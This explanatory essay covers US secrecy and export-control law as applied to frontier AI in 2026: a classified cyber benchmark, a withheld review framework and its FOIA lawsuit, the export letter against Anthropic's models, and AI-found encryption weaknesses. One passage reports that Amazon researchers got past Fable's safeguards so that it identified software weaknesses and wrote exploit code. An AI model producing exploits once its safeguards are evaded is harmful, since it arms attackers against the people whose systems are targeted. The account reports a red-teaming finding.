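Suppose the company's staff write their own questions, run them on the company's computers and get the same score that appears in the secret report. An official cannot classify the company's score, even though a foreign spy could learn as much from it as from a leak of the government's. If the subject were nuclear weapon design, the company's finding could be Restricted Data wherever it came from. If the subject is hacking or biology, the company is free to publish unless it did the work under a government contract or used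 the government's secret material.

Borrowing a copy of a model, as the NNSA did with Claude, does not let officials classify the original. Executive Order 13526 defines control as the authority of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it. An agency that borrows a model for a month did not originate it and cannot regulate who else uses it. The government would have a better claim if it had paid for the training, because the model would then have been produced for it. Otherwise, officials who want to keep a model off the market need another law, such as the export controls they used against Anthropic in June 2026.

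### What people promise when they receive secrets

A company that never deals with the government owes it no secrecy. To receive the results of a classified test, the company needs employees with security clearances, who must sign a standard nondisclosure agreement. They promise never to reveal classified information to anyone not authorized to receive it, and to ask officials if they are unsure whether something is classified. They remain bound by the agreement after they change jobs. People with access to intelligence secrets usually also agree to submit relevant writing for review before they publish it.

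Courts enforce these promises strictly. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book about the fall of Saigon because he had published it without the review he had agreed to. The government did not claim in the case that the book contained secrets. *The Progressive*'s editors had made no such promise, so the government had to rely on the Atomic Energy Act to stop them.

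A company can also promise more secrecy than classification law would require. Federal rules require companies with classified contracts to get approval before releasing even unclassified information about those contracts. A company that joins a voluntary test could agree in its contract not to disclose that the test took place. Breaking that agreement would not be a crime if the information was unclassified, but the government could sue or refuse to work with the company again.

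### Can a developer publish its own tests after a classified verdict?

A developer can probably publish its own results if it got them without the government's help. Suppose a company's model completes seven of ten simulated break-ins in the company's own test, and a government official later tells two cleared employees that the model is above a secret threshold. The company can still report seven out of ten, but it cannot say that the government agrees or that the score is above the official threshold.

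The answer is less clear if the official's comments influence what the company does next. If he mentions a particular weakness and the company designs a test for it, the choice of test reflects a secret. Under Executive Order 13526, a classified fact restated in new words is still classified, so officials could object to the test's results. A company that had already planned the test would have a good defense if it had kept dated records.

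A cautious company could separate the employees who hear the government's classified finding from those who write its public reports. The writers could then publish freely because they would know nothing secret. But they might publish reassuring results that their cleared colleagues knew to be wrong, and those colleagues could not explain why the report needed changing.

Companies do not seem to face any general ban on publishing their own results on hacking. Anthropic covered hacking at length in a system card in September 2026, even though the government by then had, or was supposed to have, its own classified test for the same ability.

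### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order gave officials 60 days to create a secret test and a voluntary review.

The secret test is "a classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security build the test, but the Director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. This could mean setting the threshold, judging each model, or both. WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, takes it to include judging each model.

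The order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities", and it directs the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The law firm warns that a developer might learn little about how the government judged its model and would have few ways to dispute the result. The order's final section makes this worse because it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

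Under the voluntary review, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can improve the security of critical infrastructure.

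The 30-day period in the second step ends when the partners get the model, which could be weeks before the public does. Press accounts often describe it instead as the 30 days before public release.

The order also makes the government's access subject to "nondisclosure requirements." It lists them with protections for intellectual property and against insider threats, so they seem meant mainly to stop officials from leaking the company's model. But agencies could write terms that also bind the company.

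Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for developing or releasing them. This clause limits only that section and does not affect other laws. Wilson Sonsini notes that the clause does not mention export controls, and thinks a covered frontier model would be a strong candidate for them. A developer that volunteers a model for review might therefore give the government a reason to restrict its sale.

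The word "classified" appears only once in the order, to describe the benchmarking process. The text does not make a company's own results, its weights or the voluntary framework secret. The order covers only hacking, so its threshold does not apply to a model's ability to help with biological or chemical weapons.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

The first sign that secrecy would spread beyond the benchmark came on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross among the officials who told the centre to stop publishing until the government had carried out the order. Companies would continue to submit models for testing.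 The website reported more than 40 published evaluations, but that figure may include completed evaluations that CAISI never published.

CAISI published reports on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House in a June 26 letter to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd (2026) argued that the DeepSeek reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe products and that open findings help other researchers. He supported the NSA's role in testing and wanted it to work with CAISI.

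Officials could stop the reports without classifying anything, because CAISI's findings are government information and an agency can decide not to publish its own findings. That makes the halt harder to challenge than a classification decision, because officials do not have to identify any harm that publication would cause. Members of the public can still request unpublished reports under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the government would need a legal reason to refuse.

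The halt has outlasted its reported purpose. The order's 60 days ended on August 1, but the centre was still not publishing its research in early November, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. By then it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent leader. Two former officials told the news agency that the centre's officials had recently been asked by the White House to report informally to one of its offices. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its low output may therefore partly reflect a lack of staff and direction, but a shortage of money would not explain why it stopped publishing so suddenly.

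### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework around the deadline and kept it private. On August 4, its staff reviewed the document with companies, and three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among those at the meeting. Companies that weren't invited did not know what the document required, and allied governments did not know whether they could become trusted partners.

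At this stage the White House did not seem to be claiming that the whole framework was classified. TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale* described the benchmark as classified and the framework as unclassified. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reported that a White House spokesperson defended the decision by saying that some materials are unclassified but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The White House also argued that national security tests could contain classified information.

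### The lawsuit over the records

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under FOIA on August 7. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. On September 1 it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's science office, the Commerce Department and the Treasury in federal court in Washington. The group called the reviews a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Berg 2026, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). It asked the judge to order a search by September 15 and the release of all non-exempt records by September 30 (Protect Democracy 2026).

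The science office quickly produced 132 pages, but officials had blacked out nearly all of them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, received a copy from the group. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the pages showed almost nothing except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

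The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the list of trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms for companies that joined GOLD EAGLE, which the government had set up in July as a clearinghouse for software weaknesses. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the records it had found.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a website that reports on AI incidents and lawsuits, describes the government's letter and the index attached to it. The index lists 30 records, 60 pages in all:

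- The framework, a seven-page document dated July 31.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24. The government identified this as the record on its legal authority.
- Emails to AI companies and one Commerce Department letter, 46 pages in all, naming the trusted partners that could have early access to a covered model.

None of the records describes the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

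The government cited four FOIA exemptions. The most relevant to classification is Exemption 1, which protects records only if officials have properly classified them under an executive order. The government applied it to the framework and the emails, so it now treats at least part of the framework as classified, although the spokesperson had earlier talked about keeping unclassified material private.

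Two explanations are plausible. The framework may always have included secret details of the benchmark, in which case the earlier remark was imprecise. Or officials may have classified the framework after Protect Democracy asked for it. Executive Order 13526 allows that, but only document by document and under the direction of the agency's head, deputy head or senior official for classification. A judge would probably want to know who made the decision and when.

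The letter warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which is close to the executive order's test for Top Secret information, "exceptionally grave damage". The evidence for this warning matters more than its exact wording, and judges usually defer to officials on how much harm a disclosure would do. Exemption 1 is therefore probably the government's strongest argument.

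The argument is less convincing for the emails. The government can classify them because it wrote them, but it said it had derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director. An AI company already knows its own customers, so announcing that a particular bank was using its model would reveal none of the government's information, unless the company added that the government had approved the bank. If officials sent the names by ordinary email to staff without clearances, a judge might also doubt that anyone had considered them secret at the time.

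The government's other grounds are narrower. Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, and the government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law protects warnings about cyber threats that companies share with the government, and it is hard to see how rules for reviewing AI models would count as such warnings. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information, so it fits the customer lists well.

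Exemption 5 protects internal deliberation and legal advice. It fits a draft order better than a finished framework, because courts have held that agencies cannot use this exemption to hide the rules they apply. The government also gave the details to outside companies, which weakens any claim that the framework is an internal document.

The emails are dated from June 25 to September 17, so the government was already approving trusted partners more than a month before it finished the framework.

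As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions. Protect Democracy could ask the judge to examine the records privately, which might settle whether officials could safely release parts of the framework. The government said in its letter that they could not.

### The reasons for secrecy and for publication

The best reason for a secret benchmark is that publishing the test would spoil it. A developer could train its model on the questions, and a foreign government could use them to measure its own hacking tools. A published threshold would also help criminals identify the models most worth stealing. A Semafor columnist added that early knowledge of a model's abilities could help the United States in offensive cyber operations, which it would want to keep private anyway.

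These reasons apply to the questions and scores, and perhaps to the threshold. They are much weaker for a seven-page framework that, judging by the order, explains how a company applies and how long the government may keep its model. Separately, companies may stop sharing their customer lists if the government publishes them, but it could withhold the names and still publish the rules.

Critics think that secret rules invite favouritism. Joe Allen, writing for Protect Democracy, notes that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before. He argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release products and which customers get them. The order's text does not support the claim about releases, since it disclaims any licensing power, but the emails support the claim about customers,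 at least for early access. The export controls on Anthropic show that the government can block a release without a licensing system, so a company may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer, told Marcus that secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", and for mistakes that openness could prevent. The risk of mistakes may be the stronger argument, because it applies even if everyone is honest. If a reviewed model later attacks a real company, outsiders cannot tell whether the government missed the danger, used an outdated test or never tested the model at all. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

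Others compare AI with cars and medicines, for which the government tests products or sets standards and explains the results to the public. The comparison is limited because a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help an attacker, while a published crash test doesn't help anyone cause a crash. But it is a good argument for publishing who does the testing, how they reach a decision and whether a given model went through the process.

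### The Federation of American Scientists' proposals

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed changes that would keep the benchmark secret. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it mainly objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors.

FAS wants the Defense Department to use federally funded research centres as independent assessors. These are private, nonprofit bodies that do research for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, so they could check a secret test without making it public. They also don't depend on AI companies for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. FAS acknowledges that an extra reviewer would take time and money, but thinks this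 is manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department.

The assessors would be more independent of the companies than of the government. A centre that relies on Defense Department contracts might hesitate to tell the NSA, which is part of that department, that the agency's threshold is wrong. The assessors' reports could also be secret, so the public would have to trust a second group of experts whose work it could not check.

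FAS also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISSI's parent body, to consult the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency and publish criteria for trusted partners. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does. A rural hospital or a small bank could then work out whether it qualified for early access, and a rejected applicant could point to the rule it thought officials had misapplied. This proposal seems easier to adopt than the first, because the criteria need not name any partner or reveal a model's score.

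Neither change would bring back CAISSI's public evaluations. The White House would have to let the centre publish again, as Budd asked in June.

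## Which other laws can keep privately made knowledge secret?

Outside the nuclear field, two kinds of law can stop private individuals from sharing what they have worked out. The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government order an inventor to keep an invention secret, but only after the inventor has applied for a patent. Export controls limit what technical knowledge people can share with foreigners, but they mostly stop applying once the knowledge is public. In the late 1970s the director of the NSA wanted broader control over private research on cryptography but had to settle for a voluntary review. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off access to two of Anthropic's AI models.

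### From patent application to secrecy order

A patent normally requires the inventor to publish how the invention works. Congress passed the Invention Secrecy Act in 1951 so that the government could prevent this when publication would be dangerous. The process has five steps:

1. The inventor applies for a patent. The Patent Office screens the application and shows it to the armed services, the NSA or DOE if its subject might affect national security.
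2. The head of the interested agency decides whether publishing the application or granting the patent would harm national security.
3. If the agency asks for a secrecy order, the Commissioner for Patents must issue one, as the Patent Office explained in the Federal Register (2026). The application then stays unpublished and the inventor gets no patent.
4. The order lasts one year. The agency can renew it for another year at a time, according to PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Input on Secret Patent and Export License Forms*.
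5. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and can claim compensation.

The order covers the invention itself, so it still applies if the inventor withdraws the application. An inventor who knowingly discloses the invention loses the right to a patent and risks a fine of up to $10,000, two years in prison, or both.

Compensation is slow because the inventor can claim it only after the Patent Office has confirmed that it would grant the patent without the secrecy order. The claim goes to the agency that asked for the order, and it can cover both the damage the order caused and any government use of the invention. If the two sides cannot agree, the agency can pay up to 75% of what it thinks is fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Lost earnings are hard to prove when no customer has ever seen the invention.

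### How many inventors are under an order

At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table of Patent Office figures. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, nearly three times as many as the year before, and rescinded 40. The Navy and the Air Force asked for most of the new ones. The NSA asked for two, after asking for none in the previous four years.

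These totals overstate how much private knowledge the government suppresses. Of the 2024 orders, 94 covered inventions that contained classified material, and 145 were of a type that mainly prevents export. Another 102 were general orders, which forbid the inventor to disclose an unclassified invention to anyone without permission.

Secrecy orders on people who are neither government employees nor contractors are called "John Doe" orders. FAS counted 43 of them among the 85 new orders in fiscal year 2018. The latest figure is 18 in fiscal year 2025, when 6,543 orders of all kinds were in force. It comes from *Your patent sucks*, the transcript of a video about secrecy orders, so it is less reliable than the Patent Office's own numbers.

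Aftergood (2007), in *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly in 2007*, called John Doe orders a constitutional anomaly because they appear to infringe on private speech. He noted that nobody had successfully challenged them in court. Inventors cannot easily predict whether they will receive one, because the government's latest public list of sensitive subjects dates from 1971.

### No application, no order

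The Act applies when a patent application would make an invention public. It doesn't reach someone who posts a discovery online, publishes it in a journal or keeps it as a trade secret without applying for a patent. The physicist in the earlier example, who finds a fast method for breaking a widely used code, could receive a secrecy order if she tried to patent the method, but the Patent Office would have no power over her if she published it without applying.

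This gap is especially wide in mathematics and computer science, where researchers often publish without seeking patents. The Act would also do little to restrict findings like the encryption weaknesses that AI companies reported in late 2026, because people rarely have a reason to patent a flaw in someone else's code.

Congress partly closed the gap for nuclear inventions. Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using special nuclear material must report it to the government within 180 days, unless they describe it in a patent application by then. No similar duty exists for other dangerous subjects.

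### The dispute over private cryptography, 1977 to 1981

For decades the NSA had little competition in American cryptography, the study of codes. That changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first sharing a key.

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published much of the new work in the field. He said he was writing as a private citizen, and warned that discussing cryptography at meetings with foreigners present might violate the arms export rules. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two of his students' papers himself, because Stanford's lawyers thought they could defend a professor more easily than a student.

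The NSA then used the Invention Secrecy Act against two private inventors, who both received secrecy orders in April 1978. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on a cipher device. Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had used their own money to develop a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios.

The order against Davida prevented him from discussing his research with colleagues, and his university's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly. The government lifted the order in June. The NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, attributed the Davida order to a bureaucratic error. Nicolai and his partners complained to the press and to Congress, and the government lifted their order in October.

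Inman still thought there was a problem. In a January 1979 speech, he argued that unrestricted publication could make foreign codes harder to break and American communications easier to attack. He wanted a public discussion of new controls, possibly including a law that would let the government restrict private publications on cryptography. The controls would have applied to a core of information whose release was likely to damage national security.

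Inman's proposal was the closest the government came to extending nuclear-style secrecy to another subject. Like the born-secret rule, it would have applied to researchers who had no connection with the government, but it was narrower because it would have required some likelihood of harm.

In May 1978 the Justice Department had advised the White House that the arms export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint when they required scientists to get a licence before publishing their own ideas on cryptography. A new law would have faced the same serious constitutional objection, although Congress could have made it more likely to survive by defining its terms precisely and providing for quick review by a judge.

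Instead, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group in 1980 with the NSA's encouragement. Baum co-chaired the group, and its members included Davida, Hellman and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 it recommended a voluntary system in which authors would send manuscripts to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, explaining them as far as secrecy allowed, and authors and journals could refuse.

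Davida dissented, arguing that the NSA had not shown that private research was doing harm, and that even voluntary restraint would weaken a field the public needed for its own security. But most researchers could accept a review they were free to ignore, and the agency got an early look at some of their work without risking a court case.

In January 1982, Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, suggested that reviews could cover other subjects, including computer hardware and software. Scientists objected and the idea went no further.

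Secrecy orders on cryptographers did not end completely. In January 1987 the Patent Office issued one, at the Army's request, on a method of proving identity that Adi Shamir and two colleagues in Israel had invented. The inventors had already presented the work at conferences, and the order required them to warn Americans who knew about it. The NSA reportedly helped get the order withdrawn, presumably because its voluntary reviews relied on academics' goodwill.

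Some researchers now propose compulsory reviews of AI research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists pre-publication review among 28 ways to check compliance with an international halt to AI development. Under such an agreement, governments would ban some research, so an author could not refuse a reviewer's changes, whereas a cryptographer could in 1981.

### Export controls on knowledge

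American export controls apply to information as well as goods. The State Department regulates military technology, and the Commerce Department regulates civilian technology that also has military uses. Commerce's rules, the Export Administration Regulations, define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use something that the rules control.

An engineer who emails such information to another country has exported it. She may also need a licence to show it to a foreign colleague in the United States, because the rules treat this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's home country. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose.

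Export controls do not apply to most published information. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects this exception to the First Amendment's protection of access to information. Because of the exception, a researcher may need a licence to send an unpublished method to one foreigner, but not to publish it for everyone. Under the Atomic Energy Act, publishing a secret would be a more serious breach than sending it to one person.

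Encryption software was for a long time an important exception. The State Department regulated it as a weapon until 1996, when President Clinton moved most of it to Commerce, which still required licences to post code online. Three people challenged these rules on free-speech grounds:

- Phil Karn, an engineer, asked to export a cryptography textbook and a disk with the computer code printed in it. The State Department allowed the book but not the disk. In 1996 a federal trial judge in Washington dismissed his challenge.
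- Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. In May 1999 an appeals court panel ruled, two to one, that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because officials had too much discretion and no firm deadlines.
- Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course. In April 2000 another appeals court held that computer source code is protected speech, but sent the case back because the rules had changed.

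The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion in Bernstein's favour in September 1999 so that more judges could hear the case. In January 2000 the government allowed people to post encryption source code if they notified officials, and the rehearing never took place. The rulings therefore support the idea that code can be speech, but none sets a binding precedent that stops the government from requiring a licence to publish it.

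Later disputes have also ended without an answer. In a case about arms export rules, the Second Circuit (2020) decided that the law firm bringing it did not need a licence for what it planned to do, so the constitutional question no longer mattered. In a case about files for 3D-printed guns, the government similarly asked the court to dismiss the claims because the State Department no longer regulated those files, according to the Western District of Texas' *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023).

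### The letter about Fable and Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and gave it to selected organisations instead (Forrest, 2026, *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*). On June 9 the company released two successors that shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners.

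Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It was to apply until Commerce replaced or withdrew it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

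The letter did not require Anthropic to shut the models down for Americans. But the company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software weaknesses and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's tests found that less capable models could do the same.

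The administration took the finding much more seriously. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but some outside experts agreed with the company. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised an open letter against the restriction, told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that he had seen no evidence that Amazon got anything from Fable that other public models could not provide.

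Lutnick lifted the restriction in two stages. On June 26 he exempted some trusted organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that he credited the company with "significant progress" on the risks. On June 30, 18 days after imposing the controls, he withdrew them for both models. Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day.

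By then Anthropic had trained a new misuse filter, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and faster warnings about ways around its safeguards. According to DW, the German broadcaster, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after the company agreed to detect and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. The letter therefore gave officials leverage over the company's safeguards, in addition to imposing a temporary ban.

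### Did Commerce have the authority?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce require one company to get a licence without first making a public rule. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, an online legal journal. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls Lutnick's letter the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

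The letter relied on two provisions, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

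Neither fits easily. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to all foreigners, including those from allied nations. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the statute's consultation and public notice requirements, and whether Commerce had judged other companies' models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

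The biggest doubt is whether using a model over the internet is an export, since the user gets answers but never receives the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department did not treat remote use of software as an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend Commerce's authority to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that authority.

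Commerce could reply that access to a model can reveal the technology inside it. In distillation, for example, a competitor sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay argues that this reply is unconvincing because the deemed-export rule does not cover finished software, even though engineers can sometimes work out the original code from it. Commerce's argument would be stronger if it had evidence of large-scale copying, but the letter did not give that as a reason.

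The exception for published material might also have helped Anthropic, since anyone could sign up for Fable. The argument is weaker for Mythos, which only selected partners could use. A court could also have rejected it for Fable, because giving the public access to a service is not quite the same as publishing the software.

No judge ruled on the restriction. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its law firm. As in Bernstein's case, the government removed the restriction before a court could make a lasting ruling, so Commerce could try the same approach again.

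### Knowledge or a product?

In practice, the letter restricted access to a product. It did not classify anything or forbid anyone to publish what they knew about the models. Americans could still legally have used Fable if Anthropic had been able to offer it only to them. Customers could still show foreign friends answers Fable had already written, unless another export rule covered the content. If officials had thought the model contained Restricted Data, releasing it to uncleared Americans would also have been a problem.

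The letter came closer to restricting knowledge when it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Some of them needed the weights and unpublished technical details to do their jobs, and the deemed-export rule was meant to control the sharing of such information with foreign colleagues. Rozenshtein points out that this could have kept away some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Commerce could also try to control a model's answers. Rozenshtein thinks an answer could count as technology if someone needs the information in it to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for a cyberattack. That control would restrict knowledge, and it could apply both to the developer and to a user who passed the answer to a foreigner. But the June letter named only the models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

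## Who kept the encryption weaknesses found by AI models in 2026 secret, and on what authority?

Anthropic and OpenAI themselves withheld the details of the weaknesses, after consulting the US government about what to disclose and when. As of December 5, 2026, there was no public evidence that an official had classified the findings or ordered the companies to keep quiet. The NSA reportedly asked both companies to pause their research on cryptography, but they seem to have been free to refuse.

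Much of the public alarm came from confusing two sets of findings. On November 30 Anthropic published theoretical results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist future quantum computers. Separately, Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses in encryption that already protects the internet. They reported those weaknesses to the government and did not publish them.

### From the July report to the November rumours

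In July Anthropic published attacks that its Mythos Preview model had found on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a simplified version of AES, a widely used encryption standard, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). Neither attack affected systems in use, so Anthropic had little reason to keep them secret.

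Anthropic was more cautious with its lattice results. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the company sent them to several members of the group on November 16, two weeks before publication. Anthropic also gave drafts to the US government.

Word of the findings got out during those two weeks. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* lists vague social media posts by employees and claims from researchers who said they had seen the findings. On November 27 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote of an upcoming "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis", the study of how to break codes, and said it would not endanger systems in use.

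The rumours grew anyway, and by November 28 Axios was covering speculation that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, the 55-year-old question of whether every problem whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Most modern encryption relies on the answer being no.

On November 29, Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, linked to the website of the newly launched review group. The group is a panel of 21 researchers from institutions including MIT and Stanford. Many readers took the link as a sign that a breakthrough was coming. Weis then explained that the group was independent of Anthropic and that his post was not an announcement.

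### What Anthropic published on November 30

Anthropic released four papers. One describes a new theoretical way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two post-quantum standards (encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers) issued by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The method is faster than earlier ones only for keys far larger than any in use, according to The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026).

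The review group agreed that the result did not threaten current systems. It estimated that the number of quantum operations the attack needs against even the smallest versions of the standards is far larger than a 302-digit number. It expected researchers to improve the attack, but did not know whether this would make it practical.

Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the efficient kind that both standards use. The other three papers increased its confidence in unstructured lattices, which are slower. The review group recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, because existing systems would be much easier for a quantum computer to break.

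### Two government statements on December 2

Two days later, the NSA told the owners of national security systems, which handle classified information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. The agency said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use, and that these discoveries, together with quantum computing, were a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

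The same day, the NSA issued a calmer joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, and the Office of the National Cyber Director. They said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

The two statements can both be true. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, so a weakness that nobody can exploit this year still matters for military plans that must stay secret for twenty years. Most people's bank transfers don't need protection for that long. But people who read only one statement would have got a very different idea of the danger from people who read only the other.

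In its guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that are not approved for these systems. Some are common in websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies. The agency did not claim that anyone had broken any of the methods. It suggested that longer-key versions of older methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, could serve as a stopgap.

Later that day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the government's guidance. None of them explained what the discoveries were.

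A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the agencies' warning concerned a discovery other than Anthropic's lattice papers, according to the Hindustan Times' copy of the report, *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Many people had assumed the agencies meant those papers, but there were already good reasons to doubt it, because the NSA had referred to several companies and left the lattice standards in place.

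### Confirmation on December 5

NIST posted a statement late on December 3 expressing confidence in its post-quantum standards and promising a faster timetable for retiring older ones. The statement named no algorithms. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, noted that NIST seemed to be discussing only the published lattice work. He also pointed out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that NIST had not linked the statement from its home page or news pages.

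On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed the main facts in a joint statement. They wrote that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies did not consider them an immediate threat to the public. The companies also said that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers.

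The White House shared the statement on social media, alongside one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. An unnamed US official told Caputo, Pantazi and Kay that nobody was draining bank accounts and people did not need to hoard food (*The world is not ending*, 2026).

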